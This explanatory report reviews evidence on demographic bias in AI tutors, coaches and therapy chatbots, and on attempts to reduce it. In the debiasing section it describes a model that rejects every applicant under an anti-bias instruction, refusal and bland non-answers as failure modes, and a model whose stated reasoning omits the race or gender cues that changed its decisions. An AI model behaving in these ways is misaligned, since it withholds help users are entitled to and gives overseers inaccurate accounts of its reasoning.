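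Language may matter more than a stated nationality. Xu and Hu also had their two models judge the severity of depression in social media posts, both in the original English and in Chinese translation. GPT-4o underestimated the severity of 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English. For Qwen3, the figures were 46 and 17. The symptoms were the same in both versions, so cultural differences in what people report can't explain the gap. People who write to a chatbot in Chinese might therefore get less urgent advice than they need. The risk could be greater for those who mention only headaches and exhaustion, but neither study tested whether a model would recognise depression in such a message.

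## Evidence from products and real users

Testing a model outside any product, with an invented user, shows what could go wrong in a product. Whether it does go wrong depends on what information the company gives the model about each user. Whether the product leaves anyone worse off also depends on what that person would have had instead.

### What products know

Companies rarely publish their system prompts, but *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) prints one in full. It comes from a trial in five British schools, in which Google and the online maths platform Eedi used a model called LearnLM to draft messages to pupils aged 13 to 15 who had got a question wrong. The prompt contained the pupil's first name and year group, the question, the wrong answer and the misconception that probably caused it. It contained nothing about race, income, first language or earlier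 tutoring sessions, but one instruction depended on the platform's prediction of how well the pupil would do in the current quiz.

| Predicted score | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | Help with more advanced concepts |
| 60% to 79% | Check understanding of core concepts |
| 50% to 59% | Help with core concepts, using simple explanations |
| Below 50% | Use brief, simple language |

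In a product like this, a biased prediction could matter more than a name. If the platform predicted 48% for Carlos when he was capable of 65%, the model would have an explicit instruction to keep things brief and simple for him, even if his name were removed.

General chatbots collect users' details less systematically. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChatGPT can save a name a user mentions, and that Pi, a rival chatbot, asks every user for one. Some mental-health products ask for far more. Limbic Access, a chatbot that patients in England use to refer themselves for talking therapy, collects contact details, demographic information and scores on depression and anxiety questionnaires, according to *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*.

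Models don't always use the details they have about a user. They often don't connect a name or a chat history with the group it suggests, as *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) also found, and essays were an unreliable cue in the study by Yang and colleagues. Products that store a label or a score, as school software often does, are therefore probably the most likely to treat groups differently.

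### ChatGPT with the name changed

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI ran the largest audit of a real product. They took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and had six OpenAI models answer them under different user names, which suggested men and women of four races. They then used a language model to check pairs of answers for differences that reinforced a harmful stereotype.

One request asked for simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. An answer about teaching for a woman and about engineering for a man would fit a stereotype. But the same pair could easily come up by chance, and so could its reverse, so the researchers calculated a net rate:

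net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that reverse it

If 3% of pairs fit the stereotype and 2.5% reversed it, the net rate would be 0.5%. For gender, the net rate across random English requests was below 0.1% for every model. The highest rate for any task was just over 2%, when GPT-3.5, an older model, wrote stories. The other models stayed below 1% on all 66 tasks. Ratings for race were generally lower, though the judge agreed with people less about race than about gender. The accuracy and clarity of the answers did not differ significantly by gender or race.

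The audit is good evidence that a name alone seldom changes a ChatGPT answer in an obviously stereotyped way. The overall rate is low partly because many requests leave no room for a stereotype. For example, GPT-4o mini gave Melissa and Anthony the same answer when asked for 44 divided by 4. Comparing answers one pair at a time could also miss a small, consistent gap, such as a salary target that is usually a little lower for women, because any single pair would look like ordinary variation. The audit covered only names and first messages, so it left out dialect and everything a user reveals later. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine the effects on people's lives.

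Users' opinions are unlikely to fill that gap. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot over several sessions, some of them using a version with memory. Those users rated its replies as no more or less appropriate, and no more competent, than other participants did. The experiment wasn't about bias, but it suggests that people don't readily notice when a chatbot adapts its answers to them.

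### One tutor, several models

LiveHint AI is a maths tutor from Carnegie Learning, an American company that sells school courses and software. The company and three universities tested the tutor on different foundation models (Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models*). Simulated students sent the tutor a basic message and altered versions of it. Some versions added a statement such as "I am Spanish", some changed American English to Indian English, and others contained typing errors and slang.

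The company's director of AI engineering summarised the results in Digital Promise's *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025). The models reacted differently. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the tutor was more likely to switch to Spanish for the student who mentioned being Spanish, and to add explanations and use simpler language when the message had errors or slang.

The switch to Spanish resembles what Weissburg and colleagues saw when they labelled students "Hispanic", so Carnegie Learning's own instructions and course material did not prevent it. The simpler language is harder to judge, because a student who types carelessly may be confused or may just be typing on a phone. Carnegie Learning's summary gives no rates, so it shows that these differences occur in a working tutor but not how often. A fairness test of a tutor applies only to the model tested, so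 a company that changes the model behind its product has to test it again, even if the product looks the same to pupils.

### Behaviour plans for Annie and Lakeesha

Teachers also use AI to write about pupils, who may never see the result. Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that studies children's use of media, assessed four AI assistants for teachers and warned that the behaviour plans they write can show bias based on a pupil's perceived background. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes the test, in which researchers asked MagicSchool and Google's Gemini for ways to handle a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran the request 50 times with names common among White Americans and 50 with names common among Black Americans, half of them male and half female.

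Gemini's plan for Annie recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression, along with positive reinforcement. Lakeesha's called for "immediate" responses and for reinforcement of "desired behaviors". Kareem's only advised the teacher to set clear expectations and teach replacement behaviours. In *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025), Robbie Torney, who directs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, said that the plans for Black-coded names looked "pretty good" one at a time. The differences appeared only when he compared all of those plans with all the plans for White-coded names.

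Google turned off the shortcut that offered teachers these plans while it did more testing. Both companies said they could not reproduce the result. MagicSchool added that it tells teachers not to enter pupils' names, which would prevent this problem if teachers complied.

Chalkbeat describes the plans for Black-coded names as more punitive, which is a strong word for the quoted examples, because an immediate response to aggression can be calm. The news accounts give examples rather than counts, and 50 plans per group is a small sample for detecting subtle differences in wording. If half of one group's plans mentioned de-escalation, the share in the other group would have to be about 23% or 77% for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A placebo comparison between Annie and another White-coded name would also have helped.

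The companies' failure to reproduce the result isn't conclusive either, since they may have used different names or newer versions of the models, and they have an interest in the outcome. The finding deserves a larger test because a behaviour plan can affect a pupil for years. In the meantime, Common Sense Media's advice not to use AI for such plans is sensible even if the bias turns out to be slight, because the tools lack most of the information about the child that a good plan needs.

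### Trials that compare groups

Randomised trials come closest to testing for harm. Researchers give an AI tutor to randomly chosen pupils, then check whether the benefit is smaller for one group than for another. The difference depends on how well the tutor treats each group, but also on how much each group uses it and how much help the pupils had before, so equal benefits don't prove that the tutor treats the groups equally.

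*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) tested Medly, an AI tutor for science exams, in England. For four weeks, some pupils spent half an hour a week on a Medly activity, while others spent the same time revising with any other resource they chose. The Medly group scored 2.56 marks higher on a 35-mark test, an effect of 0.33 standard deviations. The researchers compared pupils eligible for the Pupil Premium, extra school funding for disadvantaged children, with the rest.

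| Pupils | Effect of Medly (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil Premium | 0.28 | −0.04 to 0.59 |
| Others | 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.52 |

The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. But the interval for it runs from −2.25 to 3.39 marks, which includes gaps larger than Medly's average benefit. Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 31% did not take the second, so the trial can't show how the tutor served them.

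*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a much longer trial of Khanmigo, with pupils who were behind in maths at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Nearly half were Black, about a fifth were Hispanic, and two-thirds qualified for free or cheaper school meals. Over two years, being assigned to Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised maths scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year. Differences in benefit between groups of pupils were small and not statistically significant, though the trial could rule out only large ones.

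It was also a weak test of the tutor, because pupils hardly used Khanmigo. In the second year, the median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without any AI. If Khanmigo had given Black pupils worse hints, this low use would have limited both the harm and the effect on their scores.

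Marginal Revolution's *More on the AI virtual tutor* (2025) quotes the World Bank on its six-week AI tutoring programme in Nigeria, where girls had been behind boys and seemed to gain more. That is encouraging about the gap between them, but the tutor might have given girls slightly worse answers and still helped them more if they had less help elsewhere.

There is even less evidence on therapy chatbots. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, which pools results from trials in adults, found that chatbots reduced depressive symptoms by about half a standard deviation compared with passive controls such as a waiting list. It also tested whether the effect varied with participants' average age and the share of women in each trial. Trials with more women may also differ in the chatbot used or the severity of symptoms, so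 these comparisons are weak evidence about individuals. Results by race or income are hard to find.

Most of this evidence may not apply to chatbots built on LLMs, because many of the trials tested older programs that follow fixed rules or choose from prepared replies. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pools trials in adolescents and young adults. It estimated a potentially large effect of generative chatbots on depression, but the estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant. Researchers can say little about whether these chatbots help some groups less until they know whether the chatbots help on average.

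### A chatbot that widened access

The best evidence in the other direction is about access to treatment. The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?* reviews a 2024 study by Habicht and colleagues of the chatbot Limbic Access. The study compared 14 National Health Service therapy services that adopted the chatbot with 14 similar ones that kept an ordinary online form. It covered about 129,400 patients and counted referrals in the three months before and after the change.

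| Patients | Change with the chatbot | Change with the form |
|---|---|---|
| All | +17.5% | +6% |
| Asian or Asian British | +39% | +8% |
| Black or Black British | +40% | +4% |
| Non-binary | +179% | −5% |

(The review gives the first figure as 15%, but the counts it reports, 30,690 referrals before and 36,070 after, imply 17.5%.)

Waiting times did not differ significantly between the two sets of services. Patients' comments suggest some possible reasons for the result. People from gender minorities mentioned the absence of a human more often than men and women did, and Asian and Black patients more often mentioned realising that they needed treatment. In the interviews reported in *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, bisexual and gender-minority patients likewise preferred to refer themselves because it was anonymous and spared them judgement.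 But self-referral alone can't explain the result, because patients at the comparison services could also refer themselves online.

The services chose whether to adopt the chatbot, so those that did may have been making other efforts to reach minorities. The rise for non-binary patients may also come from a small starting number. A referral is only the first step in care, and in a commentary on the study, described by Wigmore, the nursing professor Jacqueline Sin calls for research on whether easier access leads to good treatment and results for everyone.

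The chatbot's job was also unusually safe because it mostly gathered information for a clinician. A chatbot that gives advice has far more opportunity to stereotype. Still, the study shows that people poorly served by an existing service may prefer a machine, so removing a product because of a bias could harm the same groups.

Those groups may already depend on chatbots more than others do. Word In Black's *Is AI Failing Black Americans in Healthcare?* reports that, in RAND's survey of young people, Black respondents were about five times as likely as White ones to seek mental-health advice from a chatbot at least monthly. The true ratio could be very different, because only 95 of the 1,009 respondents were Black, and at the survey's overall rate of use only about 18 of them would be users. A poll by the health-research organisation KFF also found greater use among Black and Hispanic adults.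 Stigma may be another reason to choose a chatbot. *Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot*, an American survey, found that distressed people who wanted to avoid being labelled mentally ill were more likely to use one, although the effects were small.

### Whether the alternative is better

Teachers and clinicians have biases too. The Hechinger Report notes that teachers can soften their criticism of pupils from certain backgrounds, sometimes because they don't want to seem unfair or discouraging. Tan and colleagues found similar behaviour in models, and Tan thinks the models learned it from people. Chalkbeat points out that American schools suspend Black pupils more often than White ones, and more often punish them harshly for loosely defined offences such as "disruptive behavior". A behaviour plan from a mildly biased program might therefore be no worse than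 one written by a teacher.

American clinicians have long diagnosed schizophrenia more often in Black patients than in White ones. The audits compared models' diagnoses across different patient descriptions but didn't compare models with clinicians, so they can't show which are more biased. A fair comparison would give both the same cases and change only the patient's race. The small test with edited support posts made a similar comparison for empathy, and the racial gap was much larger for the online workers than for GPT-4.

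Even if a tool is biased, everyone who uses it may be better off than without it. In Medly's results, for example, taken at face value, disadvantaged pupils gained 0.28 standard deviations and other pupils gained 0.35. Both groups did better than they would have by revising on their own, but the gap between them grew by 0.07. People who care most about how much disadvantaged pupils learn would keep the tutor, though the wider gap would make those who care most about equality between the groups hesitate. I expect most parents of a disadvantaged pupil would choose to have their child use it.

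The answer changes if the tool replaces something better. Oreopoulos and Low put the cost of the Khanmigo programme at about $15 per pupil per year, whereas intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. But human tutoring raises achievement by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, roughly four times as much. A school that could never afford tutors loses nothing by using the AI, but one that dismisses its tutors to save money could leave its pupils worse off. If it is mainly poorer schools that do this, the gap between rich and poor pupils will grow even if the AI treats every pupil alike.

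In Google and Eedi's trial, human tutors checked every message that LearnLM drafted and approved about three-quarters of them with little or no change. Pupils tutored this way got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone, although the difference could be due to chance. The trial had only 74 pupils in the tutoring group, too few to compare how different groups of pupils fared. It also provides little evidence of how the model would have treated pupils unsupervised.

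### One bias repeated many times

Critics reply that a single model can repeat its bias to millions of people, while a prejudiced teacher affects a few classes. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users when Eloundou and colleagues tested it, and they warn that differences too subtle for any one user to detect could still reinforce stereotypes in aggregate. At a rate of 0.1%, a billion requests would produce a million stereotyped answers.

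Millions of pupils also have biased teachers, so large totals alone don't make the model worse than the people it replaces, but the model spreads bias differently. Suppose that teachers mark one group's essays 2 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points between teachers. A pupil with 16 teachers would lose about 2 points per essay, and luck in the choice of teachers would typically change that by only 1 point (4/√16). Now suppose that one model marks all the essays, and that its bias is as unpredictable as a single teacher's. The whole group could easily lose 6 points on every essay, or gain 2. The expected loss is the same, but if the model marks the group too low, pupils will still face that bias when they move up a year.

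If schools used different products, they would restore some of the variety, unless the products all ran on the same model. Gupta and colleagues found that models often disagree about a particular student, which suggests that this would help a little, but the models shared a tendency to write more simply for poorer students.

Central control also makes a bias easier to find and correct. Researchers can have an AI tool write the same behaviour plan 100 times under different names, which nobody can ask of a teacher. Google removed its shortcut for all teachers at once, while no school authority could change every teacher's habits in a day. But a company can introduce a bias just as quickly. Harrison and colleagues warn that an AI product's model, interface and feedback may change between a trial and its publication, so pupils may be using a version that nobody has tested.

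## Attempts to reduce the bias and their limits

A company can try to reduce bias before a message reaches the model, in the instructions sent with the message, inside the model, or after the model drafts a reply. Researchers have tried all four approaches, but mostly on sentence tests and hiring decisions, and rarely on tutoring, coaching or emotional support.

### Hiding who the user is

Software can replace a name such as "Carlos" with "the student" before sending a message to the model, then restore the name in the reply. It can also leave race, income and language status out of the system prompt. These steps fully prevent bias triggered by explicit labels, because the model never receives them. They would have prevented the large changes that Tan and colleagues found when they labelled the writers of essays.

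Even without a name, other details can reveal a user's race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed the names from real résumés and added membership of a college alumni group. Some candidates were given groups at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, and others at Georgetown or Emory, whose students are mostly White. The models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges. This preference mostly disappeared when the researchers suppressed the models' internal signal for race, so race was probably the main reason for it, rather than differences in the colleges' prestige.

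A pupil's essay can contain similar clues. When Du and colleagues swapped gendered words in essays without describing the writer, the models' comments tended to stress technical skill for boys and enthusiasm for girls. Removing dialect is even harder, because the software would have to rewrite the message and might change its meaning.

Hiding users' details also has drawbacks. An AI tutor that hasn't been told a pupil is still learning English can't offer a glossary unless it asks. A company that never records its users' backgrounds can't check whether one group is getting worse help.

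### Instructions in the prompt

Telling the model not to discriminate takes almost no effort and can be done with any rented model. In simple hiring tests, it can be enough. When Karvonen and Marks tried four anti-bias instructions, the racial gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

The gaps returned when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture. With the same instructions, the gap for Mistral Small, an open French model, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Every significant gap favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men, which looks like overcorrection. Removing phrases about diversity from one company's description made little difference.

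Small changes to the task also had unpredictable effects. The racial gap in three commercial models' decisions disappeared when they had to reason before deciding, but it returned when the instructions said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

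*Mental Health Equity in LLMs* (Haider, Gorti and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant test for mental health. The researchers gave four models three social media posts and asked how belonging to a group affects someone with a particular condition. They call these multi-hop questions because the model has to combine information from several posts. They scored the answers for bias in tone, in the treatment of demographic groups, and in the treatment of mental-health conditions. The table shows the scores before and after the researchers explicitly told the models to avoid bias.

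| Model | Tone | Demographic group | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.436 → 0.102 | 0.303 → 0.098 | 0.380 → 0.271 |
| Llama 4 | 0.674 → 0.277 | 0.491 → 0.347 | 0.565 → 0.277 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.771 → 0.309 | 0.390 → 0.501 | 0.502 → 0.386 |
| Jamba 1.6 | 0.670 → 0.194 | 0.592 → 0.191 | 0.344 → 0.520 |

Ten of the 12 scores fell, some by a lot, but two rose. Having the models play a role lowered 11 scores and raised one.

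In another version, the researchers put 16 worked multiple-choice questions before the task. One asked which of two people was a binge drinker, and the correct answer was that nobody could tell. These examples lowered every score. The paper's abstract reports reductions of 66% to 94%, but Gemma 3's scores fell by only 26% to 56%. Combining remedies could also make results worse. Adding the explicit instruction to the worked examples raised all three of Claude's scores, including its tone score, which rose from 0.081 to 0.275.

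The tables give no margins of error, so some of these changes may be noise. Claude also wrote many of the posts about race, because the original collection contained few. The questions are about groups in general, whereas a person in distress asks about their own life. The study shows that instructions can change what a model writes about mental health, but not that they make its support fairer.

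Other tests are less encouraging. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that no debiasing prompt worked consistently across demographic groups in a small Llama 3 model. In *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), which had models invent characters, a debiasing prompt did not significantly reduce any kind of bias. GPT-4's replies to Black writers on support forums were still less warm when Gabriel and colleagues told it to ignore demographics.

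Instructions meant to reduce bias can even make a model useless. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had two small models decide on invented university applications. Their bias score is the standard deviation of decisions across four races for the same qualifications, so zero means race made no difference. The table shows how three instructions affected Google's Gemma 2B.

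| Instruction | Bias score | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | – |
| Do not discriminate | 19.6 | −25 points |
| Do not discriminate, as it is illegal and unethical | 23.1 | −13 points |
| Affirmative action should have no bearing | 0 | −55 points |

The last instruction got a perfect bias score because Gemma rejected everyone, so anyone who looked only at that score would have chosen the worst instruction. Several instructions made a small Llama model accept nearly everyone instead. Larger models follow instructions much better, so a commercial tutor is unlikely to fail this badly.

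### Editing the model's weights

A developer with access to the model's weights (its internal numbers) can try to remove the biased association itself. *BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains small "editor" networks to do this.

1. The researchers take a sentence with a blank, such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", and fill it with a stereotype ("soft"), its opposite ("determined") and a meaningless word ("fish").
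2. They calculate how the model's weights would have to change to make the first two sentences equally probable.
3. An editor network turns this calculation into an adjustment to a few of the model's layers, usually late ones.
4. Training improves the editor by penalising two things: any remaining difference between the stereotype and its opposite, and any change in the probability of the meaningless sentence.

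The second penalty protects the model's general language ability. The results for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 show the benefits and drawbacks of the edits. The language score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model ranks a meaningful sentence above a meaningless one.

| Type of stereotype | Stereotype preferred | Language score |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 72.3% → 49.2% | 95.8 → 82.4 |
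| Race | 65.0% → 53.5% | 92.5 → 80.7 |
| Religion | 60.9% → 51.1% | 91.3 → 81.3 |

All three preferences moved close to the ideal of 50%, and the method beat four older methods in most of the comparisons. Xu and colleagues describe the effect on language ability as small, which is fair for some of the models. However, the edited Llama preferred nonsense in 18% to 19% of comparisons, up from 4% to 9%, and its accuracy on one reading test fell by about five points.

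Before any editing, Llama preferred the gender stereotype in 72% of the original sentences, but in only 45% when the researchers replaced the key words with synonyms. Much of the original test score may therefore reflect particular words rather than a general stereotype about girls. Editing Mistral 7B moved its score on the synonym test from 48% to 58%, further from the ideal.

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) retested BiasEdit on ten small models with slightly longer examples. In one, "My neighbor is Hispanic" is followed by either "He doesn't speak English" or "He went to college and is a teacher". BiasEdit lowered the preference for the targeted stereotype in 72.5% of runs. A debiasing prompt did so in 45%, and two methods that remove a "bias direction" from the model's internal activity did so in 35% and 42.5%. Only BiasEdit did better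 than a method that moved scores at random, which would succeed about half the time.

The fixes also had side effects. Chand and colleagues combined the stereotype and language scores into one measure of quality. Across all four methods, this measure improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases for the targeted bias, and got significantly worse in 31.5% of cases for other kinds of bias. The figures for religion are uncertain because they come from only 78 examples, but it is still reasonable to conclude that a developer who reduces gender bias, for example, should check that racial bias hasn't grown.

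Nobody appears to have tested whether these gains carry over to tutoring or advice, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only sentences. The gains may well not carry over, because advice can be biased without containing a stereotyped sentence, for example by setting a salary target $2,000 too low.

### Finding and suppressing the signal

Editing stereotypes out of a model would be easier if they were stored in a few identifiable places. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) looked for such places in GPT-2 Small and a Llama 3.2 model with about a billion parameters. He trained a classifier on the models' internal activity to tell stereotyped sentences from their opposites. The classifier was right 80% of the time for Llama, and switching off about 5% of the neurons it relied on reduced its accuracy to chance.

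Switching off the most influential neurons in Llama itself reduced its preference for stereotypes only slightly, from 58.2% to 57.7%. D'Souza's explanation is that many neurons carry the same information, so the rest can pass it on when some are missing. The model still had plenty of the signal that the classifier had lost. His models are very small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence of how larger ones store stereotypes.

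A developer can instead suppress the whole pattern while the model is running, which is called activation steering. Karvonen and Marks used a form of it in their hiring tests. They first found the direction in the model's internal activity that best separated White-sounding from Black-sounding names. Then, for each new applicant, they replaced the value along that direction with the midpoint between the two groups:

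new activity = old activity − (old value − midpoint) × direction

Suppose the average value is 6 for White-sounding names and 2 for Black-sounding ones. The edit sets everyone's value to 4 and leaves the rest of the activity unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender at every layer.

This reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below one, even with the realistic details that had made the instructions ineffective. It is the best result so far on a realistic task. The directions came from simple invented cases, yet they also worked on real résumés and on the college clues. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

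The same idea has worked less well elsewhere. Nguyen and Tan reduced Gemma 2B's racial bias by 37% to 57% by averaging its internal signal for race across applicants, but the edit could fail when they changed the prompt's format. *DSO* (2025) reports that existing steering methods work poorly when the goal is equal outcomes for different groups, and proposes training the edit directly for that goal. All these methods need access to the model's internal activity, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have.

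Reducing bias is also harder in advice than in hiring. An employer has no good use for a candidate's race, so nothing is lost by suppressing it, but a counselling chatbot may need to understand why race matters to someone who has just described racism at work. Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests couldn't show whether their edit would make such a conversation worse.

Equal outcomes don't prove that a model has stopped distinguishing between groups internally. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 approved mortgages at the same rate for applicants with Black-sounding and White-sounding names. Its internal activity still differed between the two groups, and amplifying that difference reversed almost all decisions in some cases. The researchers added up to 40 times the normal difference, so the result doesn't show how the model treats ordinary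 applicants, but it does show that a model can pass an audit and still contain internal differences that tampering, or perhaps a later change, could turn back into biased decisions.

### Having the model check its reply

The last chance to catch a bias is after the model has drafted an answer. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) uses five practices that psychologists teach people who want to reduce their own prejudice. One is to disregard a person's group, look for facts about them as an individual and adjust the first judgement. The model writes a reply, applies a practice to it in three steps and then revises it.

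Guided revision, with or without extra training, ranked ahead of 11 earlier methods, including BiasEdit, across three models and five bias tests, and it did little damage to the models' reasoning. The five practices worked about equally well, so revising may matter more than which practice the model follows.

The main tests used sentence preferences, multiple-choice questions and ambiguous pronouns. Revision could well help with a tutor's reply that assumes a student named Carlos has trouble with English, because the assumption is visible in the text. It is less likely to help with a salary target suggested to a woman, because the model has no equivalent figure for a man to compare it with.

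### Four ways to get an answer wrong

Reducing one fault can produce another. Haider and colleagues print two answers Claude gave, based on the same three posts, to the question of how being Hispanic "positively" affects someone with anxiety. In the first, Claude rejected the premise and described stigma and a lack of open discussion in Hispanic culture. In the second, given after the worked examples, it listed strong families, a "push through" mindset and open discussion that reduces stigma.

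Suppose Miguel, a Mexican American, tells a chatbot that he has been anxious for months and hasn't told his family, and asks what he should do.

| Fault | The reply | What Miguel may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Hispanic families often see anxiety as weakness, so look for support elsewhere | The help of a sister who would have listened |
| Overcorrection | Your close-knit family is a great strength, so start by telling them | His privacy, if his father reacts badly |
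| Refusal | I can't advise on this, so please contact a professional | Any help that evening |
| Blandness | Anxiety is common, so try breathing exercises and regular sleep | Any answer about his family |

If half of the people in Miguel's position would benefit from telling their families, the first reply is wrong for that half and the second is wrong for the other half. Replacing stereotyping with overcorrection would then change who gets bad advice, but not how many people do.

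A counterfactual audit that compared Miguel with Michael would detect refusal or blandness only if Michael got a different reply. For the same reason, Gemma's bias score was perfect once it rejected every applicant. Developers who try only to close the gap between groups can therefore end up with a chatbot that is equally unhelpful to all. They also need to measure how useful the replies are to each group.

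A better reply would offer Miguel something to try that evening and ask what has kept him from telling his family. However, someone in distress may not want to answer questions.

### Changing the product

Asking users what they want is the most promising change to a product's design, because the advice then doesn't depend on a guess. A career coach could ask every client to rank pay, hours and security before giving any advice. Shea and colleagues' negotiation coach already asks for a target price, although their trial didn't test whether asking reduces bias. No published audit seems to compare a coach's advice to men and women with and without such a question.

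A product could also show users what it assumes about them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), by Yida Chen, Aoyu Wu and colleagues, describes a prototype that displays a model's internal estimates of traits such as the user's age and gender, and lets the user change them. A simpler version could list the name, marks and notes that the product has stored. Asking the model to explain its assumptions would be a poor substitute, because the hiring models' reasoning consistently left out race and gender.

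An AI tutor could give an essay the same core criticism whoever wrote it by working in two stages. The model would first list the essay's main faults without any information about the writer. It would then word the comments for that pupil, and the software would check that they still covered every fault. An English learner might get plainer sentences but would still be told that the argument lacked evidence. This design seems untested, and it wouldn't remove bias triggered by the essay itself.

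Companies should also repeat their audits whenever they change the model, because even a small change can affect its biases. Carnegie Learning and OpenAI have each compared several models in this way, but there is little public evidence that companies audit every update. Tripathy and Buckmann deliberately made a fair model biased by training fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer. Zhao and colleagues found that extra training in teaching skills narrowed some gaps in a tutor and widened others.

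Such a test need not be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of d standard deviations between paired replies, a company needs roughly

number of pairs = 7.84 / d²

Detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 200 pairs of messages, and detecting a gap of 0.1 takes about 800. Software can send that many in minutes, although checking several groups and several kinds of reply would require more pairs.

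### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for uses it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, these include systems that may determine a person's access to education, for instance by scoring exams. The Act's 2024 text also covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results are used to steer a student's learning. A tutor that marks work and chooses the next exercise could therefore be high-risk. A chatbot that only explains fractions on request probably isn't, and neither is one that advises a job-seeker, since the Act's employment category is aimed at recruiting and managing workers.

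As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which may include therapy chatbots that count as medical devices. The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. A ban on emotion recognition in schools and workplaces has applied since February 2025.

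Once the duties apply, Article 10 will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps against them. A new Article 4a, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets providers process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct such bias. This should help companies that otherwise couldn't compare groups. But Article 10 covers data and doesn't require a counterfactual audit of a system's answers, so a tutoring company might comply without ever comparing what its system tells students named Emily and Carlos.

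American state laws on AI therapy have mostly dealt with who may offer it and what companies must disclose. A 2025 Illinois law bars companies from offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. A Nevada law from the same year bars companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental-health care. Neither law requires companies to test for unequal treatment. Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots comes closer, because it gives a legal defence to companies that file and follow a policy that includes regular safety testing and measures to prevent discriminatory treatment of users. But the policy is optional, and the law doesn't specify how to measure discrimination.
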